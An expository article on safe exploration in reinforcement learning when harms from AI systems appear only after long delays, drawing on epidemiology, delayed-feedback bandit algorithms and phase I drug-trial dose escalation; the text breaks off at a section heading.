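# Safe exploration when AI harms appear only after long delays

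## What is a delayed harm, and what has it to do with safe exploration?

Safe exploration is the problem of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system can try untested behaviour and learn from the results without doing unacceptable harm in the process. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") acts, receives a score for what it did and adjusts its behaviour. An agent that only repeats its best-known action never finds a better one, so it must sometimes explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal given current information but that teach the agent about its surroundings. Exploration can be dangerous because the agent does not yet understand what those actions will do. The worst result in a video game is a lost game, but a robot helicopter that tries a new manoeuvre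 can hit the ground.

In early work, García and Fernández (2014, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*) aimed to avoid, or at least minimise, the damage that trial and error does to the learner or its surroundings. The current standard is stricter. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*) tolerate poor performance while the agent learns but require safety in every round of learning, including the first. Formally, J(n) ≤ d must hold for every round n, where J(n) is the harm expected over that round, with later harm counting for somewhat less, and d is the most harm the designers will accept. Safe exploration means trying untested actions, in training or in deployment, while keeping harm within a set limit.

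*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) illustrates how a learner can manage this with the example of a Mars rover. The rover starts on a patch of ground that its designers know to be safe, and at every step it takes a slightly noisy measurement of the safety of the ground beneath it. Because safety changes only gradually from one spot to the next, the rover can infer that some neighbouring ground is also safe, and it moves only to places that it can both reach and leave again. But if the ground felt firm under the wheels and contained a dust that seized the bearings eight months later, the rover would still mark the patch as safe, infer from it that neighbouring patches were safe too, and keep driving.

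### Release as exploration

A company that releases a new AI model to the public is exploring in the same sense. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI argues that laboratory experiments are not enough, and that it must test systems in the real world and learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. It calls this policy "iterative deployment". Like the robot, the developer takes an action whose consequences it only partly understands, watches what happens, and uses the result to choose its next action, which may be to widen access, alter the model, withdraw it or train a successor.

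As van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, introducing a new technology amounts to a social experiment even if the company only wants to sell a product, because surprises remain likely after every reasonable effort to foresee the consequences. Intention does affect whether anyone collects the results. Release is a harder case than the robot, because a robot tries one movement and mostly endangers itself and what is near it, while a release can bring millions of people into contact with a model before the first of them has had time to come to harm.

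How much experience is enough depends on the effect. Van de Poel gives the example of nuclear power. In more than fifty years of operation, engineers have learned a great deal about running reactors but very little about storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. He traces the difficulty to a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily but do not know its effects, and by the time they know them, society has often come to depend on it. Delay worsens this dilemma because it prolongs the period of ignorance without slowing the growth of dependence.

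### From exposure to bad news

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have terms for the parts of such a delay. In 1981 Kenneth Rothman distinguished two periods that people tend to treat as one. The *induction period* runs from the action of a cause until the disease exists, and the *latent period* runs from then until someone detects it. For AI, the disease becomes the harm and the cause becomes an *exposure*, which is contact with an AI system or its effects, described by which system, how much, for how long and for what purpose. *Latency* here means the two periods together, which Rothman called the "empirical induction period". Usage varies, and *In search of induction and latency periods* (Jacquez, Meliker and Kaufmann, 2007) keeps "latency" for the second period alone. It also notes that neither period is observable in practice. Doctors know when a cancer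 was diagnosed, for example, but not when its first cell appeared.

Reporting lag is the time between someone noticing a harm and word of it reaching someone who can act, who is rarely the same person. *The geography of waiting* (Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the delay before health authorities respond to an Ebola outbreak. The latent period grows because early symptoms resemble malaria, health workers treat malaria first because it is more common, and samples wait for transport and testing. Reporting lag then adds to the delay, as results move slowly through district and national offices, and people in the affected villages may know that something is wrong but have no channel they trust for reporting it. In Uganda in 2022, the authorities confirmed the first case on 20 September, and investigators later traced symptoms back to 8 August. Each step has a close equivalent in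 AI. For example, a complaint can sit unread in a support queue.

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a coding assistant. Four months later, a payments company deploys code that the assistant wrote, which contains a security flaw. Two years after that, an intruder uses the flaw to copy customer records. The company discovers the theft seven months later, and its investigators take another five months to trace the flaw to the assistant and tell the developer.

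```
Month  -4           0                      24            31              36
        |-----------|-----------------------|-------------|---------------|
      model    flawed code              intruder       company        developer
    released    goes live              steals data    finds out        learns

                    |   induction period    |latent period| reporting lag |
        |------------------------ feedback delay -------------------------|
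```

The line at the bottom of the drawing shows the *feedback delay*, the time between an action and the moment the decision-maker learns its result. For the decision to release the assistant, the delay is forty months, long enough for the developer to have made several more releases without knowing the result of this one.

The drawing depends on which event counts as the harm and which cause the delay is measured from. It counts the theft as the harm. If the flaw itself counted as the harm, the induction period would be zero and the latent period up to thirty-one months, so the outcome has to be defined before anyone can measure a delay. The cause matters too, because Rothman insisted that a disease has a long or short induction period only in relation to a specific cause. The theft has an induction period of two years measured from the flawed code, as in the drawing, but perhaps a few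 minutes measured from the intruder's attack. If the company connected the server to the public internet in month 18, the induction period measured from that decision is six months.

Other companies may be running similar code at month 12 with nothing to report. Theirs is an *unresolved exposure*, one so recent that its harm, if there is any, should not show yet. To enter those companies in the records as unharmed would be premature. (A wrong guess about the length of the wait also dilutes real effects in statistical studies, which is a problem for study design.)

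### Four sources of delay

Some harms take time because small effects accumulate. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, until the person finds it hard to consider alternatives. They present this as a scenario to investigate, without claiming that it is typical. They add that the order and combination of small failures matter, not only their number. For example, details that a user shares for separate tasks can reveal far more once a system combines them. Other papers have begun to name such harms. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes harm that follows from a single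 reply from harm that requires prolonged exposure, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) uses "longitudinal risks" for risks that arise over sustained interaction.

Some harms appear only once a threshold is crossed. When effects accumulate, a sensitive enough measurement would find a little harm early on, but below a threshold there is none to find. For example, a trading model might sell whenever prices fall. While it handles a twentieth of the market, other traders buy what it sells and no harm results. More firms adopt it, with no sign of harm so far, until too few traders are left to buy what it sells and the next dip becomes a crash. The delay is the time adoption takes to reach that point. An observer would have known to track the model's market share only if they already suspected that it mattered.

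The flawed payment code belongs to another group, in which a fault causes no harm until conditions change. A model that forecasts electricity demand also belongs here if it was trained on data from mild winters and is badly wrong about severe ones. The first severe winter may come in one year or in nine. Such delays have no typical length because they depend on the outside world and very little on the system.

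Harm can also be delayed because it passes through other people and institutions first. Suppose an AI system misstates the evidence for a treatment in a summary. A committee relies on the summary when it writes a clinical guideline, hospitals adopt the guideline at their next annual review, and patients receive the wrong treatment for a year before anyone suffers for it. Each step adds its own delay. The patients never used the system, so the definition of exposure has to include contact with a system's effects.

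### Delayed, rare, unnoticed and untraced

A harm can escape a test for reasons other than delay, and the remedies differ. Let N people take part in a test that lasts for a time T. The number of harms that the testers will catch is, on average,

N × p × F(T) × v × a

where p is the probability that the system eventually harms a given participant, F(T) is the share of those harms that exist by time T, v is the share of existing harms that anyone notices, and a is the share of noticed harms that anyone traces to the system.

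A rare harm has a small p. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to one user in 100,000, it may do so in the first minute of use, and a test with a million users should turn up about ten cases. Testing with more people solves the problem for a rare harm, but not for a delayed one, where F(T) is zero or close to it. A million people who use a system for one day and 2,740 people who use it for a year produce about the same total use, but a harm that takes six months to form can appear only in the smaller group.

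When v is small, the harm is already there but nobody sees it. A model that screens loan applications may wrongly reject people from its first day, and each of them assumes the bank had a good reason. Here the induction period is short and the latent period is long, so better observation helps immediately. The person harmed is often in the worst position to notice. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a user who reads a conversation with an assistant one exchange at a time has little chance of spotting a drift that took months, while the developer can see it in data from many users.

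When a is small, people see the harm but miss its connection to the AI. Li and colleagues observe that if someone grows isolated while using an AI companion, the companion may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led to the companion, or both. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) counts a case as AI harm only if a "chain of harm" directly links a system's behaviour to the damage. That rule is sensible for a catalogue of incidents, but she acknowledges that incident databases cannot easily capture effects that never occur as separate incidents, such as what over-reliance on AI does to education and what companions do to relationships. Delay makes tracing harder because other possible causes accumulate in the meantime. In the example of the stolen customer records, the harm at first had not happened, then had happened but gone unnoticed, and then had been noticed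 but not traced.

### What a test before release cannot observe

If every case of a harm takes longer to form than the test lasts, F(T) is zero, and so is the whole product, no matter how many people take part or how closely the testers watch. A dangerous system and a harmless one give identical results, so someone who gave that harm a one in ten chance before the test should still do so afterward.

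Induction periods usually vary from person to person, so a test may catch the earliest cases. How many it catches depends on how the risk changes over time. In *Epidemiology*, Rothman (2002) draws one curve where risk climbs quickly at first and then levels off, and another where it climbs ever faster, as might happen when people near the end of the typical induction time for some cause. Two systems could follow these curves and do the same total harm over five years, but a one-month trial would flag only the first.

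A short test also misses harm that accumulates with use. Two weeks of exposure may never hurt anyone, so even following participants for years after a two-week test would reveal little about people who use the system daily. Li and colleagues warn against inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because no sampled output was unacceptable. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) concludes that only continuous monitoring after release can detect accumulating harms such as dependency and the displacement of skills.

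Testers can sometimes reveal delayed harms sooner. They can feed the electricity model an artificial severe winter, or hire people to attack the payment code, and so create the conditions that trigger a dormant fault, provided they think of the right ones. They can also run a year's worth of simulated conversations in an afternoon. This shows how the model behaves in a long relationship, but not how the relationship affects a person, because people's skills and friendships still change at their usual pace.

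Delayed harms affect what proof a developer should require before it holds a model back. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, complained that the company's safety statement biases it towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That reading may be ungenerous, since OpenAI also writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But a rule like the one Brundage describes would let every delayed harm through, because the evidence it requires cannot exist on the day of release.

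## What do safe-exploration guarantees assume about when harm is seen, and what survives if it is seen late?

Any proof that a learner will stay safe has to specify what the learner observes and when. In most work on safe exploration, the learner observes the harm of each action right after taking it, or at the latest when the current run of actions, called an *episode*, ends. Authors tend to include this in the problem description but not in their list of assumptions. That is understandable, since many of them have robots and simulated cars in mind, and a collision can be seen as soon as it happens.

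### A limit on expected harm

The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step t the agent sees the state of its surroundings, s_t, and picks an action, a_t. It receives a reward r(s_t, a_t) and incurs a cost c(s_t, a_t), and the surroundings then move to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. The designers want the policy that solves

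maximise E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, the sums run over all steps, and d is the most harm the designers accept. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. Because cost has its own limit, an agent cannot make up for harm by earning more reward.

Discounting already gives less weight to later harms. If a step is a day and γ is 0.99, a harm a year into the process counts for 0.99^365, or about 2.5%, of the same harm on the first day. Designers who notice this can set γ closer to 1.

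The formula places no condition on when anyone learns the cost, but the algorithms that solve it do. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, keeps a running total of the cost in the current episode. Before each action, the agent adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then hands control to a cautious policy that its designers trust. If the sum reaches d, the cautious policy takes over.

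The running total leaves out harm that has not yet been seen. Suppose d is 10, each exploratory action causes 1 unit of harm, the cautious policy causes none, and there is no discounting. If harm is visible at once, the agent hands over to the cautious policy after nine actions. If each unit shows up 50 steps late and the agent has no warning of this, the total stays at zero until the first unit appears, by which time the agent has caused 50. An agent that could compute an action's harm from the current state would not need to wait, but no one can write down that calculation for a kind of harm that has never been seen.

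Other forms of the constraint depend on the same reading. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes limits on the total cost of an episode, on visits to unsafe states and on the cost of each step. It proves that all three are versions of one problem, in which the cost of each step must stay below a threshold that can change over time. For a limit on the total, the threshold is the remaining budget, and after every step the learner subtracts the cost it has just observed.

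### Widening a safe set

Another approach is SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm by Sui and colleagues that searches for good settings of a system, such as a controller's parameters, when a bad setting could do damage. Like the Mars rover in the previous section, it takes measurements as it goes and works outwards from settings known to be safe. Wendl and colleagues count it among the canonical approaches to provable safety, but note that it usually handles only a few parameters and ignores how one action changes the situation for the next.

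Wachi and colleagues use a rule of this kind for agents that act in sequence. An action is allowed if

estimated cost + margin of uncertainty ≤ threshold

As the agent observes how much harm its actions cause, its estimate improves and the margin shrinks, so more actions pass. If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop and restarts from a safe state.

Late harm can make the widening step clear more settings than it would with accurate measurements, including unsafe ones. Suppose the cost of a setting must stay below 0.5, measurements are accurate to within 0.05, and cost changes by at most 0.1 per unit change in the setting. The learner measures a cost of 0.2 at its starting point, so the true cost there is at most 0.25 and every setting within 2.5 units is safe. If the harm has not yet appeared when the learner measures, the reading is 0 instead. The learner then calculates that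 the true cost is at most 0.05 and clears every setting within 4.5 units, where the real cost may be as high as 0.7.

The learner could instead leave the measurement blank until the harm has had time to appear. This correctly records an unresolved exposure and preserves the guarantee, but the safe set stays the same size during the wait.

### Coarser feedback and outside knowledge

Several newer papers assume less informative feedback. In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024), the learner receives no numerical cost. After each action, it finds out only whether the action was safe, which is often all that a human supervisor can provide. The learner must ensure, with high probability, that every action from the current step to the end of the episode is safe. In the paper's example, a racing driver one metre from a brick wall at 100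 km/h has no safe action left, so the learner has to avoid that position well in advance. It does so using a known conservative policy that changes the situation only a little at each step. However, "long-term" here means only until the end of the episode, and the learner still gets safety feedback at every step.

An evaluator can also wait until a round of training is over. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), the evaluator watches a recording of a whole run and then labels it segment by segment, marking a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Every state inherits its segment's label, and a classifier learns from many segments which states account for the unsafe labels. An unsafe state always gets an unsafe label, and a safe state sometimes gets one because it shares a segment with an unsafe state. The errors are therefore cautious,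 so a policy that is safe under the learned cost is also safe under the real one.

Late harm causes the opposite error, in which the evaluator marks unsafe segments as safe. This error tends to last because the learner, to save the evaluator's time, submits only runs with enough states it has not asked about before. The learner therefore rarely asks again about a state that looked harmless at first.

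*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) uses only one label for each run. The learner does not know the cost of any action, the size of the budget or the number of constraints. After each step, a model estimates the probability that the run is still safe, and the step's score is the ratio of that estimate to the previous one. If the estimate falls from 0.95 to 0.38 at the fortieth step, that step scores 0.4, while a step that leaves the estimate unchanged scores 1. In principle, a label given at the end of a run can therefore count against an action near its beginning, which is progress on one part of the delay problem. But the label has to exist by the time the model is retrained. In the experiments it always did, because a script supplied the labels by applying the true safety rule.

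*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends safe exploration to language models trained on human ratings. Every version of the model run during training must stay within all limits on harmfulness, including the slightly altered versions run only to show which way to adjust the model. Raters judge finished responses before each update, and the method uses their answers to make a pessimistic estimate of the margin remaining before each limit. It then adds the logarithm of each margin to the quantity it maximises, which pushes the model away from a limit more strongly as the margin shrinks, and it keeps each update too small to cross a limit.

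If raters approve a response because its harm hasn't happened yet, the estimated safety margin is too large, the push toward safety is too weak, and the permitted update is too big. A rater can see an insult in a reply, but not how six months of such replies will affect the reader. Even when the raters are right, the guarantee requires many human judgments. The leading term in the number of judgments grows as 1/ε^8, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best safe policy, so halving ε multiplies that term by 256.

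Safe exploration cannot rely on trial and error alone. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, recall a thought experiment in which one of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss, and the learner can only guess which is which. Guarantees therefore need an assumption that comes from outside the learner's own trials, and some of these assumptions are little affected by delay.

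SOOPER builds its cautious policy from earlier data or a simulator before exploration begins, so that policy can remain safe even when harm is seen late. If the data come from, say, thirty years of hospital practice, late harms have had time to appear in them, and falling back on that practice stays safe however slowly new feedback arrives. But the agent still needs the running total of harm to know when to fall back.

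Liaw and Plaut assume that the learner can always abstain. In each round it sees an input and either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy does well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar. They prove that if the average distance of inputs from familiar ones is infinite, a learner that always commits in the first round can face an infinite expected loss. They also prove that if every input is very unfamiliar, no learner can do well, because a single trial may lose more than the learner could ever gain, while abstaining forever gives up any possible gains.

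Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and it stops committing in parts of that region where results have shown harm. The outer boundary survives delay because it does not depend on seeing harm. The stopping rule relies on results that arrive in the same round as the action. If they came a year late, the learner would go on committing throughout the region for that year with no evidence against any part of it.

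### Slow consequences and late observations

The methods above can handle a consequence that unfolds slowly, as long as it unfolds within an episode that someone is observing. The racing driver's crash comes many steps after the mistake, but the learner can still connect the two. The methods cannot handle harm that is observed only after the learner has updated its policy, because the learner has by then treated the absence of observed harm as evidence of safety.

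Suppose a developer widens a safe set once a week, and the harm from each widening becomes visible after 52 weeks. If the first widening is harmful, the developer takes 52 more steps before the first evidence arrives, each justified by the apparent safety of the earlier ones. Even if the developer then stops, harm from the later steps continues to appear for another year. If the developer instead waits for the result of each step, 52 steps take 52 years rather than one. Doctors face a similar choice when they raise the dose of a drug whose side effects come late.

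The mathematics allows designers to lengthen the episode so that it includes delayed harms. If an episode were two years of one person's use of an assistant, a harm in month 20 would fall inside it. But the learner would get its first complete result only after two years, and ten rounds of learning would take twenty years. Running a million such episodes in parallel would give much better data per round, but would expose a million people before the first result. Because safe exploration also requires the first episode to be safe, the designers would have to ensure its safety using only what they knew beforehand.

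### Learning from late reports

A separate branch of learning theory does model delayed feedback. In its basic problem, the *bandit*, the learner picks one of A actions in each of T rounds, suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and sees only that action's loss. In the delayed version, the learner sees the loss from round t after d_t more rounds, and the total delay D is the sum of all the d_t. Theorists judge the learner by its *regret*, its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

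Most work on delayed bandits aims only at low regret. *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem with a continuous range of decisions, using an algorithm that guards against the worst outcomes instead of the average one. The algorithm must be given the longest possible delay in advance. It keeps the same decision until feedback arrives, so a harmful decision would stay in place until then. The paper bounds how much worse the algorithm does than the best decisions, but it does not separately limit harm.

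*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) adds a safety requirement. The learner has a *baseline policy*, a trusted way of acting such as a standard medical treatment, and may exceed the baseline's total loss by only a very small amount. The learner should also have low regret against the best action, even if an adversary chooses the losses and delays.

These two aims can conflict even without delay. As Hu and colleagues report, Tor Lattimore proved in 2015 that if the baseline is one fixed action and the learner's extra loss against it never exceeds a constant, the learner's worst-case regret against some other action must grow in proportion to T. To stay that close to the baseline, the learner must play it almost every time, so it never collects the evidence that another action has become better. Müller and colleagues avoided this conflict in 2025 by using a baseline that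 picks every action with probability at least δ. Such a baseline already explores, and the harm from that exploration does not count as extra.

In each round, the algorithm PRUDENT-BANKER follows an exploring learner with probability α and the baseline with probability 1 − α. α starts at 1/R̂, where R̂ is an upper estimate of the exploring learner's regret, so the algorithm rarely follows the learner at first. It uses the reports that have arrived to estimate how much more the baseline would have lost than the alternatives. When that gap passes a threshold, the algorithm doubles α, resets the exploring learner and begins a new phase.

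The threshold is high enough that every phase that reaches it has saved something relative to the baseline. The first phase saves at least 1 unit (the most that a single round can lose), the second at least 2, and the third at least 4. A fourth phase that never reaches the threshold can lose at most 8. Since the first three phases saved at least 7 in total, the overall loss relative to the baseline is at most 1.

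**Hidden debt.** Delay makes this accounting unreliable because, when the algorithm runs its test, some losses from the current phase have occurred but not been reported. Hu and colleagues call these losses a "hidden debt". The reports received so far may suggest that the baseline is doing badly, while the missing ones would show that the explorer did worse. The algorithm would then double α because of savings it had never made.

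**The threshold.** To prevent this, they raise the threshold from 2R̂ to 2R̂ + ξ, where the slack term is

ξ = (√(8D + 1) − 1) / δ

The slack covers the worst that the missing reports could contain. Suppose m reports are outstanding. The newest has a delay of at least one round, the next newest at least two, and so on, so their delays add up to at least 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2. This sum cannot exceed D, so m is at most (√(8D + 1) − 1)/2. The algorithm divides each reported loss by the probability of the action that produced it, to make up for the rounds when it did not try that action. That probability is at least δ/2 during the cautious phases, so one missing report can shift the gap by at most 2/δ. Multiplying the two bounds gives ξ.

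Since D is unknown in advance, the algorithm starts with an estimate of 1. Whenever the recorded delays exceed the estimate, it raises the estimate to about twice the recorded figure, recalculates the threshold and resets α to its new, lower starting value. The algorithm can lose about 1 unit relative to the baseline in each of these stages, and the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of D.

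The expected extra loss against the baseline is therefore of order log D. The regret against the best action is of order (√T + √D)/√δ, apart from logarithmic factors. Both bounds hold on average over the algorithm's random choices, so a single run can do worse.

### What a long delay costs

Suppose a learner makes 1,000 decisions, each report arrives 100 rounds late, and the baseline gives every action at least a 10% chance. Then D is 100,000 and the slack is (√800,001 − 1)/0.1, or about 8,900. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so over 1,000 rounds the expected gap between the baseline and any alternative cannot exceed 1,000. The threshold is therefore out of reach, and the learner stays near the baseline throughout. The low initial estimate of D does not help, because it rises long before enough reports have arrived to pass the lower thresholds.

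The learner stays very near. With two actions and the constants in the algorithm's main statement, R̂ is about 29,000 at this value of D, so the explorer would act about once in 29,000 rounds.

The formula for ξ is generous, since it has to cover every possible pattern of delays. With a constant delay of 100 rounds, no more than 100 reports are ever outstanding, whereas the formula allows for 446. For 1,000 decisions and δ = 0.1, the last column of this table shows how much slack would be enough if the learner knew that the delay was constant:

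| Delay of each report | Total delay D | Slack ξ | Slack for a known constant delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1,000 | 884 | 20 |
| 10 rounds | 10,000 | 2,818 | 200 |
| 100 rounds | 100,000 | 8,934 | 2,000 |

Even the tailored figure for a delay of 100 rounds is twice the largest possible gap. Delay is only part of the problem in so short a run, because with the same constants, 2R̂ alone exceeds 1,000 over 1,000 rounds even when every report is immediate.

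Longer runs help because the slack grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, while the largest possible gap grows in proportion to T. For a constant delay of k rounds, the slack drops below that gap once T exceeds about 8k/δ². With weekly decisions, a delay of 52 weeks and δ = 0.1, that takes 41,600 weeks, or 800 years. The tailored slack cuts this to 20 years. Both figures leave out R̂ and assume that the alternative beats the baseline by the maximum amount every week. The safety guarantee therefore still holds under long delays, but learning becomes impractically slow.

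The regret bound supports the same conclusion. In the example, √(D/δ) is exactly 1,000 before any constants, so even a learner with the worst possible loss in every round would satisfy the bound.

A better algorithm might avoid some of this regret, but not all of it. Even without a safety requirement, regret must grow at least as fast as √(D log A) in the worst case. Hu and colleagues present a further lower bound of order √(D/δ) as proof that no safe learner can improve on theirs. But their appendix derives this bound for delays of one round each, so D is roughly equal to T. For longer constant delays, the same formula gives only √(T/δ), which is the regret that the safety requirement causes even without delay. Their proof therefore leaves open whether long delays must increase every safe learner's regret as much as they increase this one's.

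The experiments involve hardly any delay. In simulations of 50,000 rounds with 100 actions, only about 3% of the reports came late, and the total delay D ranged from 1,545 to 3,927 rounds, an average of less than a tenth of a round per decision. If every report took 52 rounds, D would be 2.6 million. The baseline put 90% of its weight on the action that turned out best in hindsight. PRUDENT-BANKER lost less than one rival method and more than another, which had been given that best action as its default. In the setting where late reports were one round late, PRUDENT-BANKER did slightly worse than its own baseline for most of the run. In the two settings with more variable delays, it did better than its baseline for long stretches. As intended, α fell back whenever the recorded delays exceeded the estimate.

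These runs cannot have used the constants from the proof. With 100 actions and the δ of 0.001 used here, 2R̂ is at least 91,000. The gap over 50,000 rounds can hardly exceed 50,000 while α is at its starting value, so α would never have risen. The simulations show the mechanism working at less conservative settings, which the guarantee does not cover.

### What the delayed guarantee still requires

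PRUDENT-BANKER needs losses with an upper limit. In the example of 1,000 decisions, the proof allows up to 18 stages and so an expected extra loss of roughly 18 units. That is a small price if a unit is a wasted afternoon. If a unit is a death it is a large one, and for a catastrophe that would end the experiment the sum has no useful meaning. (Economists who study delayed catastrophes start from a different model.)

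The baseline also has to try every action. At δ = 0.1, the learner will take each action, including the most dangerous one, about 100 times or more in 1,000 rounds. Lowering δ to 0.001 reduces this to about once but multiplies the slack by 100, to nearly 900,000. Most trusted practices never take certain actions. The theorem doesn't cover such a baseline unless the designers remove those actions from the learner's list, and then the learner can't find out anything about them.

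Bandit problems also cannot represent harm that builds up, such as harm that takes a hundred conversations to cause, because the loss in each round depends only on that round's action. A constrained decision process can represent such harm, but it usually assumes that the harm is observed promptly. Hu and colleagues list an extension to reinforcement learning as a natural next step.

The hardest condition to meet in practice is that feedback eventually arrives and the learner can tell a missing report from a clean one. In the model, every round produces a report, even when the loss is zero, so the learner always knows which results are outstanding. In practice, most harmless exposures produce no report. A developer that has heard nothing from a user for a year cannot tell whether a report of harm is still coming or no harm occurred. If it records the silence as zero loss, it stops counting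 harm that has not yet been reported and removes the slack meant to cover it. To prevent this, someone has to check each exposed person at a set time and record the result even when nothing is wrong, as doctors who run drug trials do.

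## How do drug trials raise a dose when side effects come late?

Cancer researchers explore with late feedback whenever they first test a new treatment in people. In these *phase I trials*, a few patients start on a low dose and later patients receive higher ones, and any increase may injure someone. The aim is to find the *maximum tolerated dose*, the highest dose at which the risk of a severe side effect is still acceptable. Doctors call a side effect that counts toward this risk a *dose-limiting toxicity*, or "toxicity" for short. The highest acceptable risk is usually 20% to 30% of patients, according to *Dose finding studies for therapies with late-onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022). Such a high limit makes sense only because many of these patients have no other treatment left and researchers assume that a higher dose brings more benefit as well as more harm.

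### The 3+3 rule

For several decades most phase I trials have used some form of the *3+3 rule*, which Frangou, Holmes and colleagues (2017) describe in *Challenges in implementing model-based phase I designs*. Doctors treat three patients at a starting dose they believe is safe. If none has a toxicity, the next three get the next higher dose. If at least one does, three more patients get the same dose. The dose keeps rising until at least two of six patients at one level have had a toxicity, and the researchers then recommend the level below.

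To apply the rule, doctors must judge each patient's side effects, which they usually do at the end of the first treatment cycle, after about 28 days. That worked for older chemotherapy, which does its worst damage early, but it works badly for immunotherapy, which uses the patient's immune system against the tumour. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* (Wages, Chiuzan and Panageas, 2018) cites a pooled analysis of 576 melanoma patients who took the drug nivolumab. The median time to onset ranged from 5.0 weeks for skin problems to 15.1 weeks for kidney problems, so fewer than half of the skin problems would have appeared within four weeks. For a similar drug, pembrolizumab, the median ranged from 1.3 months for hepatitis to 3.5 months for diarrhoea.

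The nivolumab figures include mild side effects, which would not count under the 3+3 rule, but severe ones also come late. Barnett and colleagues cite a review of 445 patients in 36 phase I trials, in which 57% of severe toxicities occurred after the first cycle.

A delay of that size can cause the rule to allow a higher dose when the current one is already too toxic. Suppose a dose would eventually cause a toxicity in half of all patients. If every toxicity appeared within the window, a trial using the 3+3 rule would move to a higher dose only 17% of the time. If 57% of the toxicities appeared later, about 21% of patients would show one within the window, and the trial would move to a higher dose 68% of the time.

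Researchers can lengthen the observation window, but then each group has to wait longer for the one before it. Side effects of radiotherapy can take six months or longer to appear. In trials that combine it with chemotherapy, late side effects mean that trials using the standard design have to keep stopping and restarting recruitment, as Normolle and Lawrence (2006) note in *Designing dose-escalation trials with late-onset toxicities*. Waiting can also harm the patients whom a closed trial turns away. They may be deteriorating quickly and have no other treatment options, as Zhou and Ji (2020) point out in *Statistical Frameworks for Oncology Dose-Finding Designs with Late-Onset Toxicities*.

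### Counting part of a patient

*Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (Cheung and Chappell, 2000) introduced the best-known alternative, the *time-to-event continual reassessment method*, which lets new patients join while earlier ones are still under observation. In the paper's simulations, the method was about as accurate and safe as waiting for complete results, and it shortened a trial that could have taken 12 years to two to four years.

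Before the trial, the researchers guess the probability of a toxicity at each dose. With five doses, the guesses might be 5%, 12%, 25%, 40% and 55%. The method then assumes that the true probability at dose k is

p_k = g_k^exp(β)

where g_k is the guess and β is a single unknown number. If β is 0, the guesses are right. If exp(β) is 1.5, the drug is safer than expected, and the third dose drops from 25% to 12.5% and the fourth from 40% to about 25%. All five probabilities move together, so a result at one dose changes the estimate for every other.

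Each patient then contributes to the estimate of β. Let T be the length of the window and t the time a patient has spent in it. A patient who has had a toxicity gets a weight w of 1, and a patient who has not gets w = t/T. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the results so far for a given β, is the product over all patients of

- p, for a patient with a toxicity
- 1 − w × p, for a patient without one

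where p is the probability at the dose that patient received. The second term follows from an assumption that toxicities are spread evenly over the window. If p is the chance of a toxicity in the whole window, the chance of one in the first quarter is p/4, and the chance of none is 1 − p/4.

Suppose three patients have completed the observation window and six have completed a quarter of it, all without a toxicity. The weighted method counts them as roughly 3 + 6 × ¼ = 4.5 patients. If the true risk were 25%, the chance of seeing no toxicities so far would be 29%. A researcher who counted all nine as unharmed would calculate that chance as 7.5% and become far too confident that the dose was safe. Leaving patients out until they either finish or have a toxicity would overstate the risk instead. If a tenth patient now had a toxicity, the estimated risk would be 1 in 4, because the six who are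 well so far would be left out. The weighted method gives about 1 in 5.5.

To choose the next dose, the method combines the likelihood with a starting distribution for β, which reflects how far off the researchers think their guesses may be. It then recalculates the risk at every dose and assigns the next patient to the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

*Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* (Brock, 2023) reproduces a textbook example with the five guesses above, a target of 25% and a window of 126 days. Four patients have taken the third dose and completed 73, 66, 35 and 28 days without a toxicity. Together they count as 1.6 patients. The estimated risk is now 19% at the third dose and 28% at the fourth, so the fifth patient would get the fourth dose, which nobody has tried. Brock warns against too much enthusiasm here, since by this calculation the fifth dose is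 the most likely to be the maximum tolerated dose.

Cheung and Chappell prove that under certain conditions their method eventually settles on the correct dose. This guarantee is weaker than the safe-exploration guarantees in the previous section because it does not limit the harm to patients along the way.

### When toxicities cluster late

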